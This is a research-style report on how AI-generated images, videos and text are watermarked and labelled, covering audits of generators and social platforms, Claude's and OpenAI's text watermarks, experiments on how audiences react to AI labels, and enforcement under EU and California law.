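Most leading AI tools now mark the pictures and videos they make, but platforms often fail to turn those marks into labels. In a September 2026 test, 15 of 17 AI-made files carried a mark that software could read. When researchers uploaded the files to four large social networks, the networks labelled 61% of the uploads. The researchers also searched those networks for deepfakes already circulating, using terms such as "war" and "politician", and only a third of the ones they found had a label.

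Auditors who upload their own test files know that AI made them, but they usually can't tell whether anyone broke the law. Almost all the measurements date from before 2 December 2026, when the EU's grace period for existing AI systems ended, and many people who post AI content have no legal duty to label it.

### Marks on pictures and videos

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority adequately marked their output in machine-readable form. EU law did not yet require such marks.

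The same three researchers and two colleagues ran a smaller check on 21 September 2026, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). They asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic picture and a video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers inspected each file's metadata and tried the public checking tools for C2PA, Google's SynthID and OpenAI's images. They found a machine-readable mark in 15 files. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

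This looks like a large improvement, but the two audits can't show how large. The second audit covered a fifth as many tools, all of them popular, and took one or two files from each. Smaller generators may be no better than before. The second audit also left out models that people download and run on their own computers.

The European Code of Practice recommends both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Eleven of the 17 files had signed metadata that the C2PA tool could verify, but only four of those, from Google, OpenAI and Runway, also had a watermark the researchers could detect. Other files may contain watermarks that only their providers can detect, so the true number could be higher. The files from Meta, HappyHorse and Kling had only unsigned metadata.

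Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had already reported in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures and videos from its own AI tool, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Google had become more consistent since October 2025.

### The watermark in Claude's writing

A provider can mark plain text only through the choice of words. Google has done this in its Gemini products since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new versions of its AI model, Claude, would do the same. The EU requires such marks on text from newly launched systems, but Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, and users cannot switch it off. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

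A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it might continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose, but with the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit it.

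Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which picks words in a kind of tournament. In the simplest form, the model draws two candidate words, and the key gives each a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss. The model uses the word with the higher number, or either word if they tie. When the candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a word chosen without the key.

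In a passage with 100 such choices, marked text would therefore contain about 75 ones and other text about 50. Unmarked text would almost never reach 75 by chance. With only eight choices, the expected counts would be six and four, and unmarked text would reach six or more about one time in seven. The real system runs several rounds of the tournament, but it still needs a fairly long passage. It also needs text where more than one next word is possible. Computer code often has only one correct next word, so the key can't affect which word is chosen.

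Many users objected to the announcement. Some said the watermark would spoil Claude's writing and break its code, and others suspected that it secretly identified them. There were also complaints that it was useless because anyone could remove it, and that it was sinister because nobody could. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that these last two complaints contradict each other. A program said to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The business press reported that some customers were cancelling their subscriptions, but there is no reliable count.

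Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity to hide clues about a text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused the companies of treating words as interchangeable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned of a more practical problem, that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy up or translate a human draft could end up with a document marked as AI. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words for a detector to find the mark. A translation does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

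### Testing the complaints

Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison. They also can't run a similar one on Claude, because they can't get the same model without the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For each of 500 questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer, and a second unmarked answer that used different random numbers, to show how much answers vary without a watermark. By their measures, the watermark changed the prose no more than a new set of random numbers did. Another AI model, which compared the answers without information about which were marked, rated most pairs as ties and showed no clear preference in the rest.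 Human readers might notice differences that it missed.

Both models also wrote code for 364 programming problems. Gemma's code passed its tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's passed 60.7% with it and 63.8% without it, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Detection worked less well. Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked answers. At that setting, it caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56% to 59% of passages twice as long. On code, it did barely better than guessing. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The complaint about broken code was therefore mostly wrong, at least for this version of the method, and the bigger problem is that AI-written code may in practice go unmarked.

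OpenAI reports better results for its text watermark, which it announced in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in writing about psychology, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones at the same rate of false alarms. It did much worse on mathematics and, as the title says, on edited text. OpenAI tested its own product and used different models and texts from Nemecek and colleagues, so the difference in their results doesn't show which watermark is better.

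False alarms may also be more common for some groups of people than for others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on essays whose writers had all used only the AI help that the rules allowed. Essays by non-native English speakers carried stronger watermark signals than those by native speakers, because the AI had changed more of the non-native speakers' wording. A detector would therefore flag their essays as AI-written more often. Of the seven general test suites for watermarks that the paper reviews, only one, for audio, reports results by language or group of people.

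### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic said that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. This was easy to test on Claude itself, and outside inspection has so far found neither. Checking most of Anthropic's other assurances requires information that only the company has. It has not published how strongly it applies the watermark, or how much of Claude's output is too predictable to receive one. A provider could therefore leave most code unmarked without outsiders being able to tell.

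The dispute about privacy is even harder to settle. Anthropic says that nobody can trace the watermark to a person or an organisation, which is true if all customers share one key. If each customer had a different key, the company could find out where a text came from by checking which key fitted, and the text would look no different to anyone else. Nemecek and colleagues do not allege that Anthropic does this, but they say that no outside experiment could prove or disprove it, so settling the dispute would require an independent audit of the keys.

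They wrote in September, when Anthropic had promised a detector but outsiders could not yet use one. By early December the company had opened it to selected organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. These organisations may now be able to measure how often the detector finds the mark, though they still can't inspect the keys. Stellman (2026) observes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test a text at all. Anthropic has also extended the watermark to many of its older models, but some do not apply it reliably under all settings.

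The EU's AI Act seems to have changed what providers do with text. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, partly because it feared false accusations and extra burdens on non-native speakers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents its new watermark as a response to the Act, and Anthropic gives the same reason for its own.

But OpenAI followed the law's limits much more closely than Anthropic did. It is introducing the watermark in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU. For businesses that build their own products on its models, the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on anywhere in the world. Some of those businesses are providers under the AI Act and have to mark their output in the EU. The decision to mark therefore falls partly to companies whose customers may prefer unmarked text, and a regulator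 would have to check many companies instead of one. The reaction to Anthropic's announcement gives other providers an obvious reason to choose OpenAI's approach. OpenAI may only have wanted to start cautiously, and it says that a regional start gives it room to learn.

### Test uploads to social networks

Well before any European or Californian law on the subject took effect, several large platforms had promised to read providers' marks and label AI content.

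In October 2025 Indicator published an audit of 516 test posts containing AI-made images and videos. Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube together labelled only 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether content was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. Some failures began with the generators, such as when Meta left out the standard metadata.

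The September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues covered more generators but far fewer files. From an empty account, they posted all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube, then checked for labels 24 hours later. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, for a total of 36 out of 59 uploads. Two files, both from Luma, had no machine-readable mark. Of the 52 uploads of the other files, whose marks nobody had tampered with, the platforms labelled 34, or 65%.

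Some of the misses are puzzling. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, which both carried it. X labelled everything from Google, OpenAI, Runway and its sister product Grok, but nothing from Adobe or CapCut, whose metadata was also signed. YouTube missed marked videos from OpenAI and Grok but labelled the Luma video, perhaps because of a detection system it had introduced in May.

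Instagram's labelling has probably improved a great deal. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. But five files is a very small sample, and the researchers may have happened to upload them in a way that works well. YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content in March, according to IPTC, but missed the only OpenAI video it received in September. One video isn't enough to show that YouTube got worse, especially as the researchers had made it with a tool for developers.

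No law in the EU directly required these labels when the three tests were done. The Digital Services Act names labelling as one way for the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but they may choose others, such as removing or demoting posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues say they did not assess whether the platforms were complying with the law.

### Marks that disappear on the way

The researchers then downloaded their test posts where they could, to see which marks would remain in a copy saved by someone else. The platforms had removed most of the original marks. The marks that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could find, probably because they were watermarks rather than metadata. Only four of the 17 original files had a detectable watermark.

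TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signed metadata to the downloaded files, recording that it had labelled them. YouTube did this for some files. A clip saved from Instagram or X and posted elsewhere will therefore often reach the next platform with no readable trace of its origin, even if the first platform labelled it correctly.

Most of these marks disappeared without anyone trying to hide anything, although a determined user can remove marks deliberately. EU law did not forbid losing marks unintentionally, and California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data had not yet taken effect.

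### Deepfakes already in circulation

Test uploads show what platforms do with fresh files from well-known generators. To find out what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 of them from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They used 20 search terms, 15 on subjects where false content could do harm, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and 5 on AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

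Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. At least two of them judged each post, using the Commission's definition of a deepfake, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that 177 posts were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and that 75 were deepfakes.

Of these deepfakes, 43 came from the searches on risky subjects, and 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 48%. For all AI content and deepfakes found in these searches, labelling rates on individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but they are based on too few posts to rank the platforms reliably. Across both kinds of search, the median deepfake with a public view count had 160,000 views.

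The researchers identified AI content by eye and counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label. The true labelling rate could be above or below 33%, because platforms might label convincing deepfakes more or less often than clumsy ones.

Labels were much more common on posts the researchers found through the AI-related terms. People who tag a video "madewithai" are already open about using AI, so they may be more willing to tick the platform's disclosure box. The tag could also have helped the platforms' detectors. The table shows the difference in the full collection of posts, beside the results of the test uploads.

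| Platform | Test uploads labelled, March 2026 | Test uploads labelled, September 2026 | Posts with a label, AI-related searches | Posts with a label, searches on risky subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | 74% | 19% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% | 50% | 11% |
| X | Not tested | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% | 33% | 5% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
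| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last two columns are shares of all posts, including those not made by AI, so they are not success rates. X's 1% could mean that it overlooks most AI content, or that searches there return less of it. The researchers chose search terms likely to turn up risky or synthetic material, so the figures are weak evidence about the platforms as a whole.

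Platforms labelled 65% of marked test files but only a third of the deepfakes in circulation. The gap is understandable because the test files came straight from large, mostly law-abiding providers, while a deepfake may come from a generator that leaves no mark. Its creator may also have removed the mark, or it may be a copy of a copy that lost its metadata on another platform. The study can't separate these causes, though its downloads suggest that the last is common.

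Even when a post has a label, viewers may not see it. On Instagram, 40% of labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open, as did 18% on YouTube. X and TikTok always showed them directly. Some creators or generators had instead put signs in the picture itself, but these were often easy to overlook. Of 31 posts with such a sign, 14 had only the small Gemini symbol in a corner, which informs only viewers who recognise it.

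The platforms' own figures don't supply the information missing from the audits. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* describes counting posts whose AI label users saw or clicked on, but that count doesn't measure how many posts lacked a label they should have had. The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but users can't pick out the decisions to label.

### What users declare

Until recently most labels depended on the people who posted the content. AI Forensics, a European research group, looked at popular search results on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that about half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram carried a label or an AI hashtag, and that creators had applied most of the labels. Two months later the group studied TikTok accounts that post AI videos automatically. Creators had labelled 30% of the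 posts and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

By August 2026, creators accounted for about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms that reveal who applied them. The platforms' automatic checks now produce more labels than creators' declarations do. This doesn't mean creators have become less honest, because automatic labels may have been added to posts whose creators had never declared AI, and the audits covered different kinds of posts.

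Only one of the deepfakes found through searches on risky subjects had a caption that used any of the AI-related terms. Whether the others broke EU law depends on whether the people who posted them were acting professionally. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have wider rules, though Instagram's cover video and audio but not still images. X offers creators a label but does not require them to use it.

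American political campaigns also usually fail to disclose their use of AI. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to a Fortune report that month. Only some states require a notice on certain AI-made election material, so this figure doesn't measure how often campaigns broke the law. It probably understates non-disclosure, because videos that disclose their use of AI are easier to find than convincing ones that don't.

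Scientists comply no better, although their duty to disclose comes from journals instead of the law. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that most of the journals they studied had an AI policy, which usually required authors to disclose AI use. Signs of AI-assisted writing spread about as fast in those journals as in journals without a policy, and hardly any recent papers declared it. The researchers had to infer AI use from the wording of papers, much as Ershov and colleagues inferred paid posts on Twitter. Some journals don't ask authors to declare help with grammar and style, but those exemptions would have to cover nearly all AI use to explain so few declarations. It is more likely that authors see little to gain from declaring AI use and that editors who suspect undeclared use can't easily prove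 it.

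## How audiences treat labelled and unlabelled content

TikTok posts that disclosed the use of AI received 7% to 8% fewer likes. A creator who leaves the label off avoids that loss and may also benefit from the labels on other people's posts, because in some experiments, labelling some of the AI content made viewers trust unlabelled content slightly more. Labelling only some fakes could therefore lead people to believe more fakes in total, although the effects measured so far suggest that labelling a third of them does more good than harm.

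### What a label costs the creator

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-made content. The published 2026 version covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Likes fell, and other engagement, such as comments and shares, was 7% lower.

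TikTok did not assign disclosures at random, so creators who disclosed may have differed from those who didn't. Eight accompanying experiments avoid this problem and also found that disclosure reduced engagement. Carney and his co-authors attribute the fall to a weaker bond between viewer and creator, rather than to doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI. Participants thought that creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. Engagement did not fall when the AI tool seemed to take skill and work, as with some Photoshop filters.

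In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) found much larger effects in two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. They showed people Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label than with the human-created one, and 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced label. For informative posts, the gaps were 27 and 13 points, as Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

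These figures probably overstate what a creator loses on a real platform. The comparison was with posts labelled as human-created, and ordinary posts have no such label to reassure viewers. The participants also had good reason to notice the labels, whereas viewers on a real platform may miss them, in which case the creator loses nothing. Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, and that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels, though many more may have seen them without clicking.

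Other studies found no loss. The research firm MediaScience tested four ways of labelling video advertisements as AI-generated, and none of them hurt the advertisements' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. This fits Carney and his co-authors' explanation, since few people feel a personal bond with an advertisement. In a Chinese experiment with 479 people, which Lau describes in *This Video Was Made by AI*, a disclosure on a product video made participants more willing to engage with it, though they thought less of its quality. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that adding detail to a label did not change engagement among 105 participants. Vague labels may do more damage. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that people avoided content with ambiguous labels more than content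 with clear labels or none.

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do, so the TikTok figure is the better guide to behaviour. That figure is an average, but a creator whose followers value a personal connection probably loses more.

A 7% loss of audience may be too small to make hiding AI use worthwhile. In Wu and colleagues' model of the creator's decision, hiding it to avoid that loss benefits the creator only if the platform catches less than about 27% of concealment, with their other assumptions unchanged and no added penalty. A creator who expects to lose half the audience would hide AI use even at much higher detection rates.

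### Whether the cost will fade

Nobody seems to have published field data on whether labels put audiences off more or less as they become common. The closest evidence is about perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which is more representative than the volunteers in most such experiments. An AI label made an article seem less accurate, but the effect was smaller when the researchers made the use of AI more salient. People might therefore mind AI less as they get used to it, though a reminder during a survey is weak evidence for the effect of years of exposure.

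Two experiments, however, give no sign that the effect of labels is shrinking over time. In December 2023, an "AI-generated" label reduced Americans' belief in misleading pictures by 0.14 standard deviations. In April 2025, a similar label reduced Germans' belief by 0.27 standard deviations. The experiments used different pictures and took place in different countries, so they don't show that the effect is growing either.

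How much an AI label reduces trust may depend on how much human work remains alongside the AI content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If the same holds for social media, a label could harm creators most while feeds contain plenty of both human and AI content.

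Creators who disclose their use of AI can lose less trust by explaining why they used it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which readers objected less to AI-made news pictures if the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than if it said it was saving money. But readers still trusted the publisher more when it used real photographs. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law that makes everyone disclose therefore doesn't remove the incentive to hide AI use.

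### How far a warning weakens a deepfake

Warnings make people less likely to believe deepfakes. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake in which a fictional official seems to admit taking a bribe. In one of their three experiments, 86% of those who watched it without a warning concluded from the video that he was guilty, compared with 47% of those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake. In a later experiment with a vegan influencer's fake confession to eating meat, a similar warning reduced the share who believed it from 88% to 56%.

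About half the warned viewers still relied on a video they had been told was fake. Some presumably didn't believe the warning, but many who believed it also relied on the video. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Only 10% to 12% of viewers reached that conclusion when background noise covered the confession.

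Only 34 to 75 people received the specific warning in each experiment. The story was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered as they would about a crime film, where viewers call a character guilty while knowing that an actor is playing him.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. The deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Some viewers first saw a warning, on screen for at least five seconds, that the content was likely to be false. The warning clearly reduced their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had never watched the video did. A platform's label is usually less conspicuous and mentions only AI, so it would probably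 have less effect.

Labels seem even less effective at reducing the influence of arguments. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written did not significantly change that effect. This is less worrying than the deepfake results because an AI-written argument can still be sound, whereas a fabricated confession is not evidence of anything.

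### Trust in content without a label

In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and co-authors showed people news headlines, some of which carried fact-checkers' warnings. The warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines but slightly increased belief in the others, as if the fact-checkers had approved them. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment it was about a third as large as the effect of the warning. More prominent warnings made both effects larger and left the ratio about the same.

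In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the events had really happened. Six posts had news photographs, and the other six had pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels, while the other participants saw labels on three of the AI pictures.

A label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who had seen labels elsewhere, the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI pictures, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. The labels may therefore have mainly increased trust in real photographs, which is a benefit.

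In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States to judge the claims in 24 posts. Half the posts had AI-made pictures, half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures, and 82.1% when the AI pictures were unlabelled. The troubling result is that people in the groups that saw labels were also more doubtful of true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

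Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on a standard measure, where zero means no better than guessing, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it makes sense, because participants treated an AI label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, when it only describes how the picture was made. An old photograph of a real riot with a false caption gets no AI label, so it looks more trustworthy beside posts that have one.

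Participants relied on the labels even when many were wrong. For one group, the researchers left a third of the AI pictures unlabelled and labelled a third of the human-made ones. This group caught fewer of the false claims shown with AI pictures than people whose labels were all correct. Yet about three-quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on real social networks.

Other experiments found different effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of AI labels on text headlines, which found that the labels did not increase trust in unlabelled ones. The Debrief describes an experiment with short science posts in which an AI label could make misinformation seem more credible. General warnings can also reduce trust in real content. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people only that deepfakes exist, the share who relied on the fake bribery confession fell from 86% to 63%, but belief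 in a real version of the video also fell, from 90% to 82%.

Explaining how the labels work may not prevent the implied truth effect, which persisted in earlier research even after participants learned the labelling policy. Labelling authentic content may work better. When Pennycook and his co-authors added a "verified" label to some headlines, the unlabelled ones no longer gained credibility. Cameras that sign their pictures could make a similar label possible for photographs.

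### If a third of the fakes carry a label

Suppose a platform shows someone 100 fake videos, and they would believe 50 of them if none were labelled. The platform labels 33, close to the share of deepfakes on risky subjects for which Rijsbosch and colleagues found a label. If a label reduces the chance of belief by nine percentage points, in line with the German experiment, the viewer believes 41% of the labelled fakes. The total number of fakes they believe then depends on how they react to the 67 without labels.

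| Reaction to the unlabelled fakes | Share of them believed | All fakes believed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More suspicious, because labels are a reminder that fakes exist | 45% | 44 |
| No change | 50% | 47 |
| Slightly more trusting, as in the German experiment | 52% | 48 |
| Much more trusting, because the viewer expects the platform to label nearly every fake | 60% | 54 |

In the last case, the viewer believes more fakes than if the platform had labelled nothing. This happens whenever trust in the unlabelled fakes rises by more than about 4.4 points.

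More generally, let s be the share of fakes that are labelled, d the fall in belief in labelled fakes, and r the rise in belief in unlabelled fakes. Labelling increases the number of fakes believed if (1 − s)r is greater than sd. With the German ratio, where r is a fifth of d, this happens when the platform labels less than a sixth of fakes; with the ratio from Pennycook's first experiment, it happens below a quarter. A platform that labels a third is above both limits, but not by much. The calculation also assumes that r is fixed, but people may well trust unlabelled content more as labels become more common.

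The table leaves out genuine videos, which also gain or lose trust. Suppose the viewer also watches 100 genuine videos and reacts to them as they do to the unlabelled fakes. In the last case, they believe about four more fakes but ten more genuine videos, so they make fewer mistakes in total. They are worse off only if believing a fake does nearly three times as much harm as doubting a genuine video, which is plausible when the fake is a recording of a candidate released just before an election. In the first case, they believe about six fewer fakes and five fewer genuine videos, which is hardly an improvement.

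The 67 unlabelled fakes are also unlikely to resemble the 33 labelled ones, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label. The fakes that gain trust may therefore include most of the dangerous ones.

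## Enforcement and the placement of duties in AI provenance law

European regulators could fine the largest AI providers billions of euros for failing to mark their output, but a shop with sales of €200,000 a year risks a fine of at most €6,000 for posting a deepfake without a label. California's AI Transparency Act doesn't penalise the shop. Both laws mainly threaten companies that regulators can easily find and that already mark most of their pictures and videos, and put much less pressure on the people with the most to gain from hiding their use of AI.

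### Fines and supervisors in the European Union

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so the shop risks a fine of at most €6,000.

Suppose the shop would earn €200 more by leaving the label off. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if its chance of having to pay were above 1 in 30. Authorities must consider how serious and deliberate a breach was, so the fine for a first offence would probably be much smaller. If it were €600, the chance of paying would have to be above 1 in 3. The owner might worry about losing customers or the account, but the fine alone gives little reason to label.

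National authorities supervise most companies that use AI. But under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a start-up that builds an image generator on another company's model. A national authority also supervises the frying-pan shop, whichever generator it uses.

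The amendment lets the AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, appoint outside auditors and order the company to explain how a system works. If a company ignores an order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. The office can also close a case by accepting binding promises from the company, which the office must publish.

National authorities may be less prepared. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. Some of the others may have had a working authority but not reported it, or may have caught up since. But the late authorities are responsible for nearly all deployers, the hardest group to supervise.

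Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, but this will probably help as little with convincing deepfakes as it did with hidden advertising. 高 describes a separate channel through which people who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially. This looks more useful, because a large provider's engineers can use it to report a secret breach.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice get easier treatment. Authorities will mainly check whether they follow the Code, and may reduce a fine if they do. A company that hasn't signed should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's point by point. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, and more have joined since. Signing doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, but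 an authority short of staff may be tempted to check only a signatory's documents and not test its marks.

Neither the EU nor California appears to have announced a fine for a missing mark or label by early December 2026. The lack of announced fines is weak evidence about compliance, because European authorities gained their enforcement powers only in August, according to the European Commission (2026), and providers of older systems did not have to mark anything until 2 December. Authorities could also be investigating without having announced it.

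### Penalties in California and campaigns in China

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, shows that only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue to collect it. A provider that breaks the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is close to the maximum penalty for the largest American hospitals, many of which failed to publish their prices properly despite that penalty. A court may have to decide whether a provider that releases a million unmarked pictures in a day has committed one violation or more.

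The penalty doesn't depend on turnover, so it weighs most on small providers. A sum that Google would hardly notice could ruin a hobbyist who runs a public image generator. Large providers probably have more to fear from the EU's fines, and if they use the same marking system everywhere, those fines will benefit Californians too.

California partly offsets this by making breaches easy to find. Each provider must offer a free verification tool that accepts an uploaded file or a web address and that other software can use. A journalist or competitor can make a picture with the provider's generator and use the tool to check for the mark. But the provider may limit access to the tool to prevent malicious use, and a member of the public who finds a breach can only pass the evidence to a government lawyer.

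The rules for licensees rely on the provider knowing about a breach. According to Morrison Foerster, if the provider sends a formal notice instead of ending the licence, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it has done. If the licensee does not comply, the provider must report it to the attorney general.

But providers do not have to look for breaches, and a provider that never looks will have little to report, much like the manufacturers who say they could not determine where their metals came from. If an outside researcher tests a licensee's product and sends the provider the results, the provider can no longer easily say it did not know.

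China's internet regulator relies heavily on periodic campaigns in which it has platforms remove content and close accounts. The numbers it publishes after these campaigns measure its own activity. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many posts should have carried a label. A rise in removals could mean more violations or a more thorough search.

### Exemptions that invite substitutes

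California's old threshold of one million monthly users could have encouraged providers to stay small or split a service in two. The legislature repealed it so that the duties would also cover people who download and modify open-source systems, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model.

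Besides the two-million-user threshold for platforms, the 2025 text covers a messaging service only if users can send content to more than 100 people at once. A service could avoid the law by capping its groups at 100 people. This would annoy anyone who runs a larger group, but it would be much easier than turning visitors away to stay under the user threshold.

The exemption for a "minor modification" looks less dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) lists the alterations that counted as minor in the June version of the bill, including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes of colour. Cropping a photograph can mislead people, but it can't put a politician in a room where he never was. The EU exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the material. This wording covers techniques not yet invented,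 but a provider and a regulator can disagree about what it means.

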